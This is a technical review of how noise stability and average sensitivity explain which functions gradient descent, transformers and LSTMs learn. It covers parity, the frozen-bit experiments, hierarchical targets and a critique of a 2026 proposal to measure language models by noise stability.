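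Longer windows make the target less stable. When p pointer bits select one of several separate windows and the target is the parity of that window's w bits, the outputs before and after noise are correlated only if the pointer is unchanged, so the stability is ((1+ρ)/2)^p · ρ^w. The paper's appendix gives a larger value because it counts the chance of an unchanged window twice. With p = 3, a million connections, and a learning rate and gradient limit whose product equals the noise level, an error below 10% requires at least 17,000 steps when w = 100, but the theorem does not rule out reaching it in a single step when w = 40.

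For w = 100, the theorem requires a batch of more than 10^30 examples at each step, so in effect it describes gradient descent on exact averages with artificial noise. It does not imply that gradient descent learns stable targets, although the low-degree algorithm does learn them, and it does not cover the stability of the function that the network ends up with.

### Freezing one input bit

The second result of Abbe and colleagues concerns the learned function and uses influence. They fixed one bit, k, at +1 during training and let it vary in testing. A product of the other bits then has the same value on every training input as that product multiplied by x_k. They conjectured that networks learn the lower-degree product, which leaves out x_k, and so would behave as if bit k were always +1.

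Under that hypothesis, the error equals the influence of bit k. The learned function is correct when x_k = 1, and when x_k = -1 it is off by 2 where bit k is pivotal and correct elsewhere. Abbe and colleagues measure error as half the mean squared error, which here is ½ · ½ · 4 · Inf_k[f] = Inf_k[f].

In the four-bit example, freezing x₂ should lead the network to learn

½x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₃ - ½x₁x₃x₄

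Bit 2 is pivotal whenever x₁ = 1, so the predicted error is ½. Among the other functions that fit the training data, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients has an error of ¼, and the target has none.

Abbe and colleagues tested the prediction on a fully connected network, a transformer, and the MLP-Mixer, which replaces the transformer's attention with fully connected layers. The table shows averages over 20 runs for targets with 20 bits, 4 of which are pointer bits. Each remaining bit belongs to w of the 16 windows, so its influence is the average sensitivity of the window function divided by 16. When the window function is the three-bit majority function, the influence is 1.5/16.

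| Window function | Influence of the frozen bit | Error, fully connected | Error, transformer | Error, MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 2 bits | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Majority of 4 bits | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The prediction is accurate for the fully connected network and the transformer, but the MLP-Mixer's errors are nearly twice as large. On another target of the same kind, the Mixer's learned coefficients show a weaker preference for low degrees. Abbe and colleagues proved the prediction only for linear regression with small starting weights, on linear targets that average zero over the training inputs.

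In the four-bit example, the predicted function is simpler than the target by both measures. Its average sensitivity is 2, compared with 2.5 for the target, and its stability at ρ = ½ is 0.28, compared with 0.19. Yet it is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. When the training data leave out part of the input space, a preference for stable functions can cause errors there.

### Hierarchical targets

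A common explanation for the success of deep networks is that real data are hierarchical, with simple parts combining into larger ones. Li and Mossel (2025) showed in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* that many hierarchical functions are very unstable.

They study trees in which each function combines the outputs of functions on separate groups of bits. They assume that every function in the tree has at least a fraction ε of its variance at degree 2 or higher. If a function's inputs have correlation ρ with their noisy copies, its output has correlation at most (1-ε)ρ + ερ² with its noisy copy. Each further level lowers the correlation, so stability falls exponentially with depth.

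Noise stability and average sensitivity can rank the same two functions in opposite orders. One example is the majority of three bits, applied repeatedly, compared with ordinary majority. Each level of the repeated majority turns a correlation ρ into ¾ρ + ¼ρ³, so a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.73 after one, two and three levels. After ten levels, the function has 59,049 input bits and the correlation is 0.17. Ordinary majority on the same number of bits has a stability of 0.71 at a correlation of 0.9, so it is simpler by this measure. But the repeated majority has the lower average sensitivity. Its average sensitivity grows by a factor of 3/2 at each level and reaches about 58 after ten, compared with about 194 for ordinary majority.

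Combining this decay with the theorem of Abbe and colleagues gives an often weak lower bound on gradient descent's error. A tree on n bits has at most log₂ n levels, so a quantity exponential in depth may be only polynomial in n. For the ten-level majority, the stability at ρ = ½ is 0.035 and its fourth root is 0.43, so the bound on the error is ½ - 0.43C. A single ordinary training step could bring this bound to zero. Li and Mossel omit the fourth root when they state the condition for such partly linear functions, which makes these functions look harder to learn. Their bound is much stronger for trees of parities, where ε = 1 and stability falls doubly exponentially with depth.

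They also prove a lower bound for learners that use only approximate averages and, like the regression method of Kalai and colleagues, must tolerate wrong labels. Such learners need more than polynomial time to learn balanced trees that have depth of order log n and read bits at unknown positions among many irrelevant ones.

These results require independent inputs and a separate group of bits for each branch. They also fail for some trees whose intermediate values are not single bits. Li and Mossel construct such a tree in which every function is far from linear, but each passes the first input bit upwards alongside a majority, so the final output stays correlated with that bit. Hierarchy alone therefore does not determine how stable a target is or how hard it is to learn. Li and Mossel note that recent proofs that gradient descent succeeds on hierarchical data cover settings analogous to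 the noise-stable case.

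## Average sensitivity as an explanation of what transformers learn, 2020 to 2025

The parity of all n bits has the highest possible average sensitivity, and transformers have persistent trouble learning it on long inputs. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads an input one symbol at a time, learn it easily. Between 2020 and 2025, several groups tried to explain both this difference and some of the successes of transformers by a bias in transformers towards functions with low average sensitivity.

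A transformer turns each input symbol, or token, into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Each layer mixes information between positions through attention. For each position, an attention head scores every position in the input, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A small fully connected network then processes each position separately. For a yes-or-no question, the answer comes from the vector at one position in the last layer.

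### Why parity is a puzzle

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two limits on what transformers can compute. One concerns hard attention, in which each head copies the vector with the highest score instead of averaging. Fixing a small share of the input bits, say 10%, at well-chosen values draws the heads' attention to those bits. The output then depends on at most c of the other bits, where c does not grow with the length of the input. If the input is long enough, some free bit does not affect the output, yet flipping it changes the parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd). A transformer meant to compute parity is therefore wrong on half of all inputs that contain the fixed values.

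The argument fails for functions where a few bits can determine the output. For example, one attention head can check that a string contains no zeros by looking for a zero, because a single zero makes the answer no.

Practical transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. If all scores lie between -A and A, no position in an input of n tokens receives a weight above e^(2A)/n. With A = 1 and 1,000 tokens, that limit is about 0.7%. Hahn showed that flipping one bit then changes the final vector by an amount of order 1/n, however many layers the transformer has. As the input grows, the transformer's predictions for strings with an even number of 1s and strings with an odd number therefore become almost identical, and its confidence in the right answer falls to chance level. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it can store the parity of the bits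 read so far and reverse it at each 1.

This limit applies to a transformer's confidence, not its accuracy. The transformer could still classify every string correctly if its outputs for even and odd strings differed only slightly but always in the right direction. Hahn notes that ruling out perfect accuracy on similar tasks would settle a long-standing open problem about circuits.

Transformers can represent parity. Hahn and Rofin report that Chiang and Cholak built one that does in 2022, using layer normalisation, a standard component that Hahn's proof had left out. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a fixed size and can magnify tiny differences. But Chiang and Cholak could not reach the solution by training, and small changes to one of its weights greatly increased the error.

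The 1/n limit also wrongly implies that transformers should have trouble with a function that returns the first bit. This function's average sensitivity is only 1, but its output must change completely when that bit flips. Transformers learn it well, which is possible if the attention scores grow with the logarithm of n. With 1,000 tokens, a score 6.9 above all the others gives one position half the total weight, and a score 13.8 above them gives it 99.9%. What transformers can represent therefore doesn't explain why the first bit is easy to learn and parity is hard.

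### Random weights and random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for the explanation in the functions that transformers compute before training. They drew random weights for transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, mostly with 20-bit inputs. For each configuration, they sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks and estimated each network's average sensitivity from 10,000 strings. They divided these estimates by the input length, n, so a Boolean function drawn uniformly at random scores about ½.

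When the weights were drawn uniformly between -10 and 10, or from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs had much higher sensitivity, though still below ½. Even 12-layer transformers were far more concentrated at low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers' sensitivity fell as inputs got longer, while that of LSTMs stayed high up to 200 bits.

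These weights are much larger than those used to start normal training. With the usual starting weights, both types had low sensitivity, and the transformers' advantage was smaller. The large-weight results may reflect hard attention, since Bhattamishra and colleagues observed that their random transformers behaved much like hard-attention ones. Other researchers had shown that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers can compute everything that hard-attention transformers can. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had already shown that such circuits have nearly all their Fourier weight at low degrees.

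Random LSTMs and transformers differed more sharply in a search for parity on five bits. Among 10 million random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed parity, which is over 60,000 times the rate for functions drawn uniformly at random. None of 10 million random transformers did. If transformers produced parity once in 3 million draws on average, a search of this size would have had about a 96% chance of finding it. The search was too small to tell whether transformers produce parity less often than the uniform rate, which is below one in two billion.

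Bhattamishra and colleagues next trained transformers and LSTMs on sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Both types of network became more sensitive during training, so they learned simpler functions first. Once they had fitted the data, the transformers were consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs.

The training data here provide almost no information about sensitivity. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, and the chance that 1,000 random ones include a pair differing in exactly one bit is about 1 in 55,000. The difference must therefore come from the networks and their training. But an experiment with random labels cannot show whether low sensitivity improves generalisation.

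### Sparse targets with wrong labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested generalisation on targets that depend on only a few bits, including the parity of 4 unknown bits out of 40. With 30,000 training examples, transformers learned this target, while LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs generalised and the transformers failed to fit even the training data.

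One dataset combined the two tasks. The first of 30 bits determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. Transformers learned the four-bit parity but did no better than chance on the full parity, so their training accuracy levelled off at about 75%. LSTMs fitted all the training data but generalised only on the full parity.

The contrast between transformers and LSTMs was clearer when some training labels were wrong. With 5% to 20% of the labels wrong for the four-bit parity, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test data. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, so they had not memorised the wrong ones, although some did after much longer training. Transformers performed similarly with 10% to 30% of labels wrong when the correct label was the majority of 5 bits in an input of up to 200, or a single bit in an input of up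 to 700. LSTMs learned the shorter versions of these tasks, but their accuracy fell below 75% on the longer ones.

Bhattamishra and colleagues explicitly reject transformers' low-sensitivity bias as a direct explanation of why they learn sparse functions. One of their negative results shows why. Transformers did not generalise well on the parity of 5 bits out of 100, although its average sensitivity, divided by the number of input bits, is 0.05, half that of the parity of 4 bits out of 40, which they did learn. The relevant bits are much harder to find in the 5-bit case because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 bits from 100 and only 91,390 ways to choose 4 from 40. A bias toward low sensitivity does not help find them, since every parity of k bits has the same average sensitivity.

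The amount of data also matters. For four-bit parity, 2,500 examples could be enough, but with 1,000, transformers overfitted in every run. On tasks with inputs of varying length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well.

### Sensitive functions lie in sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin connected sensitivity to training through the loss, which is the average error as a function of the weights. Weights that fit the training data lie at a minimum of the loss, and a minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights greatly increase the error. Hahn and Rofin argue that a transformer can compute a very sensitive function of a long input only at a sharp minimum.

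It has four steps:

1. With fixed weights, attention makes most single flips change the vectors by only a small amount on long inputs. To compute parity, the network must turn each of these small changes into a complete reversal of the output.
2. Layer normalisation can do this. It subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, a change of 0.001 becomes a change of about 1.
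3. This magnification requires the coordinates to be almost equal, which a random change to the weights disturbs. If the standard deviation rises to 0.02, the same change of 0.001 becomes only 0.05.
4. The altered network is therefore much less sensitive, and so it must disagree with the original on many inputs.

The first theorem covers the first two steps. Blowup is, in essence, the product over the layers of the largest magnification that layer normalisation applies on a given input. Hahn and Rofin proved that, up to a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes for long inputs,

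C · E[Blowup²] ≥ I[f] / √n

where C depends on the size of the weights and grows exponentially with the size of some attention matrices. For parity, I[f] = n, so the right-hand side grows like √n. Longer inputs then require larger weights, more magnification or both. For majority, I[f] is itself of order √n, so the bound doesn't grow. It doesn't grow for the first bit either, and the large first-layer attention scores that this function needs do not enter C.

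The second theorem measures sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights move a distance r in a random direction. For a transformer with outputs ±1, if n goes to infinity first and r then goes to zero,

sharpness ≥ I[f]/n - (a term that shrinks exponentially with the width)

where the width is the number of coordinates in each vector and must exceed 12 times the number of layers. The first term on the right is the limit of I[f]/n as n grows.

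We can recover this term by counting pairs of inputs that differ in one bit. The original network returns +1 for one input and -1 for the other on a fraction I[f]/n of these pairs. If the altered network is so insensitive that it returns nearly the same value t for both inputs, its squared errors are (1-t)² and (1+t)², and their average, 1+t², is at least 1. The squared change averaged over all pairs is therefore at least I[f]/n. For parity, this bound is 1, which is the error of a network that always returns 0.

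At any fixed input length, a small enough change to the weights barely alters the output. But the theorem implies that even a tiny fixed change will noticeably alter the output once the input is long enough, though it doesn't give that length. The theorem also separates functions only coarsely. I[f]/n tends to zero for both majority and the first bit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one to be harder than the other.

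A solution for parity can therefore work on short strings and fail on long ones if its weights are even slightly off. The theorem also fits the observation that transformers compute parity well when they write out intermediate results. The parity of the first i bits is the product of bit i and the previous parity, so each step depends on only two values and has average sensitivity 2 for any n.

### What happened as inputs grew

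Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits and ten random starts for each case. They measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other three functions. These results exclude runs that did not fit the target closely.

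In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Sharpness later fell but levelled off well above zero. When transformers wrote out the intermediate parities, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin linked sharpness to which function a transformer learns when many fit its training data. They drew random functions of 10 bits, which have an average sensitivity of about 5, and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers learned functions less sensitive than the targets, and sensitivity was lower with fewer training examples. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs then reached flatter minima when the labels came from a learned function than when they came from the original target. This supports the proposed link between low sensitivity and flat minima,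 at least for short inputs.

The theorems describe the loss landscape, not how training moves through it, so they explain the failure on parity only if training tends to avoid sharp minima. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier evidence that it does. The theorems also cover only transformers that produce a single output and let every position attend to every other, whereas most language models let each token attend only to earlier ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) extends the theory from average sensitivity to the whole distribution of sensitivity over inputs.

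Hahn and Rofin caution that their results alone do not imply anything about generalisation on real data. A preference for insensitive functions helps only if the target function is also insensitive, and other studies have found no simple relation between flat minima and generalisation.

### Replacing bit flips with noise on one token

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the comparison to images and text. They began with a theorem about bits. It concerns transformers with linear attention, which uses the raw scores without converting them into weights that sum to 1. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, training such a network resembles fitting a linear model with fixed features. Every parity of k bits then has the same learning speed, μ_k, and a larger μ_k means faster learning. The theorem states that

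μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

Parities of four bits are therefore never faster to learn than parities of two. The inequalities do not compare even degrees with odd ones, and they allow all speeds to be equal. They even allow μ₁ = 0 with μ₂ above zero, in which case the model learns products of two bits but no single bit. This is why Vasudeva and colleagues call the bias weak. The proof adapts a result for ordinary fully connected networks, so, as they acknowledge, it does not show that transformers have a stronger bias than other designs.

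A second theorem bounds how often noise changes the output of a Boolean function. If no input has more than s pivotal bits, the outputs on two inputs with correlation ρ differ with probability at most ½(1 - ρ^(s²)). The older bound Stab_ρ[f] ≥ ρ^(I[f]) is stronger. Because I[f] is at most s, it limits the same probability to ½(1 - ρ^s). With s = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the new bound is 0.31 and the older one is at most 0.14.

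For images and text, Vasudeva and colleagues replaced the bit flip with Gaussian noise on one token. In text, a token is the vector that represents a word or word fragment. In images, it is one of the small square patches that a vision transformer processes as a sequence. Their measure is the probability that the predicted label changes when noise of variance σ² is added to one randomly chosen token of a training example. They used training examples to study which of the functions that fit the data each design tends to learn, separately from how well it generalises.

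Low sensitivity and dependence on few inputs often go together, so Vasudeva and colleagues built an artificial task to separate them. Each training sequence contains two clues to its label, a special token that appears only with that label and a majority vote among many common tokens. A single attention layer can classify the training data perfectly using either clue. At test time, the special token is the one for the wrong label, so the network's predictions show which clue it relies on.

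In one version, the special token appears three times and the vote is three to two. Replacing one token can overturn the vote but cannot remove all three special tokens, so the sensitivity is 0.29 for the vote and 0 for the special-token rule. The trained network followed the special token, and its test accuracy fell to zero. In another version, the special token appears once and the vote is twelve to five. The sensitivity is 0 for the vote and 0.03 for the special-token rule, and the network followed the vote. So it did not simply prefer the rule that depends on fewer tokens. However, the less sensitive rule also had more tokens in its favour in both versions. The first had three special tokens and a vote margin of one, and the second had one special token and a vote margin of seven. A preference for the stronger signal would produce the same results.

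### Comparisons on images and text

The table shows the sensitivity of trained networks in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments. The first four datasets contain images, and the last two contain pairs of sentences or questions that may mean the same thing. ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image.

| Data | Noise variance | Transformer | Other networks |
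|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.001 and 0.005 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| SVHN | 1 | 0.015 | ResNet-18 0.052 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.010 | Convolutional 0.045, fully connected 0.051 and 0.056 |
| ImageNet | 15 | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC (sentences) | 15 | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP (questions) | 15 | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

Transformers have the lowest sensitivity in every row, and on each image dataset the networks had similar training accuracy. ConvMixer also divides images into patches but has no attention, and its sensitivity is close to ResNet's, so patches alone do not explain the difference. The gap ranges from a factor of less than 2 on ImageNet to 75 on MRPC. Architecture is not the only possible cause, because training also differed between designs. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.001 for ResNet-18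 and 0.1 or 0.2 for the transformers.

The choice of noise matters even more. When Vasudeva and colleagues added weaker noise to the whole image instead of one patch, ResNet-18's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was 0.017, about twice the 0.008 of ViT-small (the transformer with the value 0.005 in the table). With noise on one patch, the two networks differed by a factor of more than 16. On QQP, the factor was about 2 with noise on the whole input and 3 with noise on one token.

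Vasudeva and colleagues prefer noise on one token because it separates the architectures more clearly, but the large gap between them is then partly due to the choice of measure. Attention may be especially good at reducing the effect of noise at a single position, as in Hahn's 1/n limit, and this would help less when every position is noisy.

### What the new measure gives up

Unlike average sensitivity, the new measure depends on a chosen noise variance, σ², and changing it can reverse which of two networks is more sensitive. Suppose noise moves an input along a line. Network A changes its answer everywhere beyond a distance of 3 in one direction, while network B changes its answer only between distances 1 and 1.2 in that direction. With a standard deviation of 1, noise changes A's answer 0.1% of the time and B's 4.4% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, it changes A's answer 38%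 of the time and B's 0.8%. Vasudeva and colleagues tested several noise levels on CIFAR-10 and a second one on QQP, and transformers remained the least sensitive. Values in different rows of the table are not comparable where the variances differ.

The noise can also be large. Vasudeva and colleagues chose Gaussian noise over random replacement to stay close to the original token. But for text, they rescale each vector so that its coordinates have a variance of about 1, then add noise of variance 15. This reduces the correlation between the original and noisy coordinates to about 1/√16, or 0.25.

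The theorems about I[f] do not apply to this measure either. If the inputs were random bits and the noise always flipped the chosen bit, the measure would equal I[f]/n. With Gaussian noise on real images or text, the measure is not a sum over Fourier degrees, so a low value does not bound the high-degree weight or imply that the function is close to a junta. Noisy images also look unlike any in the training data, so the measure partly reflects how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

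Earlier results on text were less favourable to transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested sensitivity on the film-review datasets SST and IMDB by replacing words at random or by adding Gaussian noise of variance 15 to one word's vector. With neither method did they find that transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs. They did not rescale the vectors before adding noise, so the same variance could be a larger disturbance for one network than for another. Vasudeva and colleagues also cite Bombari and Mondelli, who found that attention layers with random weights respond more strongly to a one-word change than fully connected layers do.

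Bhattamishra and colleagues found that networks trained on SST tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy if they were more sensitive to random word replacement. Sensitivity to Gaussian noise on a word's vector showed no clear relation to that gap.

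## The 2026 proposal to replace average sensitivity with noise stability

Most measurements of transformers up to 2025 disturbed one token at a time. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Haris and colleagues propose disturbing every token at once and measuring noise stability instead. They argue that average sensitivity extends badly to real-valued inputs. This objection is overstated, since the mean squared gradient is an exact counterpart for smooth functions of Gaussian inputs. They also argue that average sensitivity does not explain the experimental finding that language models appear to depend mainly on a few tokens of their input.

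The paper also covers single transformer layers and a training penalty that encourages stability, but its argument for replacing average sensitivity with noise stability relies on a lemma and two sets of measurements.

### A lemma on spectral concentration

The lemma turns a measured stability into a limit on high-degree weight. Let f be a function of independent Gaussian inputs with mean square ‖f‖², and suppose that noise removes at most a fraction δ of it:

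Stab_ρ[f] ≥ (1-δ) · ‖f‖²

Then, for any ε between δ and 1, at most a fraction ε of the total weight lies at degree T or higher, provided that

T ≥ log(1 - δ/ε) / log ρ

This is the earlier tail bound from noise stability, solved for T. That bound limits the share of weight at degree T and above to δ/(1-ρ^T), which is at most ε when ρ^T ≤ 1 - δ/ε. We then take logarithms and divide by log ρ, which reverses the inequality because log ρ is negative.

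For example, let ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Then log 0.5 / log 0.9 is about 6.6, so at most 10% of the weight lies at degree 7 or higher. If noise removes 9% of the mean square instead of 5%, the cutoff rises to degree 22. At 10%, the lemma gives no cutoff.

This is the form in the paper's appendix, which also contains the proof. The main text has a sign error because it takes the logarithm of 1 - δ/ε to base 1/ρ, which makes the bound on T negative. In the example, the condition would become T ≥ -6.6, which T = 0 satisfies. At most 10% of the weight would then lie at degree 0 or higher, which is impossible because all of the weight does.

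### Which tokens influence the output

Haris and colleagues studied how language models use their input by running GPT-2, RoBERTa and a small version of Gemma on sequences of 256 tokens, and added BERT in the appendix. They estimated the geometric influence of each position from gradients with respect to the token embeddings. They drew inputs from both a uniform distribution and the distribution the model had learned.

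In every model, a few positions had far more influence than the rest. The first and last positions were consistently the most influential, and no position had zero influence. Haris and colleagues connect the first position's strong influence with "attention sinks", a name for the large share of attention that language models give to the first tokens of a text. Some of the concentration of influence may therefore reflect a token's position more than its identity.

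Haris and colleagues compare these results with Friedgut's junta theorem. They write that the theorem predicts at most 1,024 tokens that each have a tenth or more of the total influence, while their plots show only 5 to 10. They conclude that the theorem's bound is too loose to explain how modern transformers behave.

This comparison cannot support the conclusion. The influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten tokens with a tenth of the total each. A sequence of 256 tokens also cannot contain 1,024 influential ones. The theorem's formula gives 1,024, or 2^10, when I[f]/ε is 10 and the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, but known proofs have much larger constants. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the size of a junta that approximates f, so f may need far fewer tokens.

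Friedgut's theorem also requires outputs of ±1, whereas language models compute real-valued scores. The theorem can fail for real outputs, as it does for the clipped sum of n bits. Bouyrie's version for geometric influence allows real outputs, but it assumes independent inputs, and the words of a text are not independent.

The measurements are still informative. If five tokens each hold at least a tenth of the total influence, then about 2% of the positions account for at least half of it. If the output were a weighted sum of independent inputs, that could mean very strong concentration. For example, if five inputs shared half of the geometric influence equally and the other 251 shared the rest equally, the five would account for 98% of the variance, because variance depends on the squares of the weights.

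But when inputs interact, a function can have the same pattern of influence and still be far from any small junta. One example is a function with 8 pointer bits and 256 data bits that returns the data bit selected by the pointer bits. Flipping a pointer bit selects a different data bit, which changes the output half the time, so each pointer bit has influence ½. Each data bit has influence 1/256. The total influence is 8 · ½ + 256 · 1/256 = 5, so each pointer bit accounts for a tenth of it.

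This function does not behave like a junta, although it has eight influential inputs by the count that Haris and colleagues use. The eight pointer bits alone do not help predict the output, which is a random data bit. A predictor needs the pointer bits and about 80% of the data bits to be right 90% of the time. "Depends on few tokens" can also mean two things here. Nine bits are enough to determine the output on any one input, but the ninth bit differs from input to input, whereas a junta has to depend on the same few coordinates every time.

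Noise stability is no better than average sensitivity at detecting juntas (functions that depend on only a few inputs), as the majority example showed. Measuring each token's influence revealed the concentration on a few tokens, and noise stability discards those individual influences.

### Tail bounds for four models

The second set of measurements compares the bounds that average sensitivity and noise stability place on high-degree weight. For inputs of 256 tokens, Haris and colleagues give the following limits on the share of weight at degree 15 and above.

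| Model | Bound from average sensitivity | Bound from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The noise stability bound is lower for every model, by a factor of 2 for BERT and nearly 10 for RoBERTa. Haris and colleagues call it the more accurate estimate. If both upper bounds are valid, the lower one is closer to the actual weight at high degrees. But nobody measured that weight in these models, so the table does not show how close either bound is.

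A lower stability bound is also less informative than it seems, because a suitable choice of ρ can always bring it down to about the level of the sensitivity bound or lower. The paper does not state which ρ produced the table, or whether it was the same for all four models.

It does not state the input distribution for the table either, and the lemma depends on that distribution. If the tokens are uniformly random, the coordinates are independent and a tail bound of this form holds for noise that redraws tokens, but the inputs are meaningless strings. In natural text, the tokens depend on one another, so the formula Σ ρ^k · W^k does not apply and stability does not bound the weight.

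The sensitivity column may report geometric influence, which Haris and colleagues measure elsewhere in the paper. If it does, dividing its values by 15 does not generally give a valid bound, as the example of the sign of x₁ showed.

But if both columns are valid and describe the same function, the stability bound can be lower only if some weight lies above degree 15, because weight at degrees 1 to 14 adds more to the stability bound than to the sensitivity bound. For RoBERTa, weight up to degree 15 adds at most 0.02 to the sensitivity bound, which leaves at least 0.17 for higher degrees. A unit of weight at degree k adds k/15 to that bound, and k is at most 256 if degree counts tokens, so at least 1% of the total weight must lie above degree 15. The table would then be evidence that RoBERTa has a long tail, which is when noise stability has the advantage.

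### Why a large mean looks like stability

The small numbers in the table have another possible source. Haris and colleagues describe the lemma as covering functions whose stability is close to their variance, but the formula uses the mean square, which also includes the square of the average output. Write f = μ + g, where μ is the average output and g has mean zero. Noise leaves μ unchanged, so

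Stab_ρ[f] = μ² + Stab_ρ[g] and ‖f‖² = μ² + ‖g‖²

When μ is large, these two quantities are almost equal whatever g is. As an extreme case, let μ = 10 and let g be the parity of 256 bits. The output is then 9 or 11, and flipping any one bit switches it from one value to the other. At ρ = 0.9, the stability is still 100/101 of the mean square, or about 99%, and the bound on the weight at degree 15 and above is 0.012.

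The bound is correct, because the parity contributes only 1/101 of the total weight. But all of the output's variation has degree 256. If we subtract the mean first, the stability at ρ = 0.9 is practically zero and the bound becomes 1.26, which is uninformative.

The outputs of language models can easily have a large mean. Probabilities, for example, are never negative, so they cannot average zero unless they are always zero. The table itself shows that the mean matters here. With a cutoff of 15, every unit of weight at degree 1 or higher adds at least 1/15 to either bound:

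- It adds k/15 to the sensitivity bound, which is at least 1/15.
- It adds (1-ρ^k)/(1-ρ^15) to the stability bound. This is smallest at k = 1, where it equals 1/(1 + ρ + … + ρ^14), and that is at least 1/15 for every ρ.

A function with mean zero, even one as simple as x₁, therefore scores at least 0.067 in both columns. Seven of the eight figures in the table are below that.

If the figures follow the paper's formulas, the constant term must hold most of the weight in all four models, with at least 99% in GPT-2, 76% in Gemma, and 70% in BERT and RoBERTa. If the figures are percentages, as the table's caption says, the true shares are a hundred times smaller and the constant terms are even larger. Alternatively, Haris and colleagues may not have divided by the total weight, in which case the figures depend on the units of the output and are not comparable across models.

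Centring the output by subtracting its mean would increase both bounds by the same factor, so the comparison between the columns would not change. The numerators would stay the same because the constant cancels, while the denominators would shrink from the mean square to the variance. GPT-2's 0.0005 would become at least 0.067, and its sensitivity bound would still be six times its stability bound.

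The centred quantity is easy to estimate from samples. If X′ is a new input independent of X, then

(‖f‖² - Stab_ρ[f]) / Var[f] = E[(f(X) - f(Y))²] / E[(f(X) - f(X′))²]

The numerator on the right measures how much the output changes under noise, and the denominator measures how much it changes when the whole input is replaced. Adding a constant to f changes neither.

Centring also reveals a limit on what the lemma can establish at a fixed ρ. For a function with mean zero, noise removes at least a fraction 1-ρ of the variance, so δ is at least 1-ρ and the lemma works only for ε above that. At ρ = 0.9, it can never show that less than 10% of the variance lies above some degree. The first example, also at ρ = 0.9, could have δ = 0.05 only because at least half of the weight was constant. Even where the lemma applies, its cutoff can be much higher than necessary. For x₁ at ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1,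 the cutoff is 14, although x₁ has no weight above degree 1.

### Measured spectra of language models

Other researchers have estimated Fourier coefficients of language models directly. One approach takes a single text and treats each word or sentence as a bit that indicates whether it is present or masked. The model's output is then a real-valued function of n bits, so each text has its own Fourier expansion.

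In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used this approach on inputs with up to about 1,000 words or sentences. They tested DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, on questions about longer passages. A few coefficients, mostly for sets of fewer than five words or sentences, were enough to predict the outputs well. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for instance, "never" and "fails" are negative separately but positive together, so they need a degree-2 term. On large inputs, the method predicted outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately.

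The low degrees are partly built into the search, because Kang and colleagues set its error-correction parameter to 5, which roughly limits the degree of the terms it can find. Their accuracy score, R², is a more independent check. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the variance of the output, over random masks. Every coefficient the approximation omits adds to the squared error, so if the approximation has no terms above degree 5, at most a share 1-R² of the variance lies above that degree. The variance excludes the mean, so a large mean cannot make this share look small.

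*ProxySPEX* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which approximations with few terms and low degree reached a high R². It adds that when a set of words has a large coefficient, smaller sets within it usually do too. These results are about the function that describes how a model responds when random words are removed from one text, and Haris and colleagues consider a different function.

Related studies count interactions instead of Fourier coefficients. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt with very little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) extracts such interactions from many models, including BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Gemma-3-12B, which are related to three models in the table.

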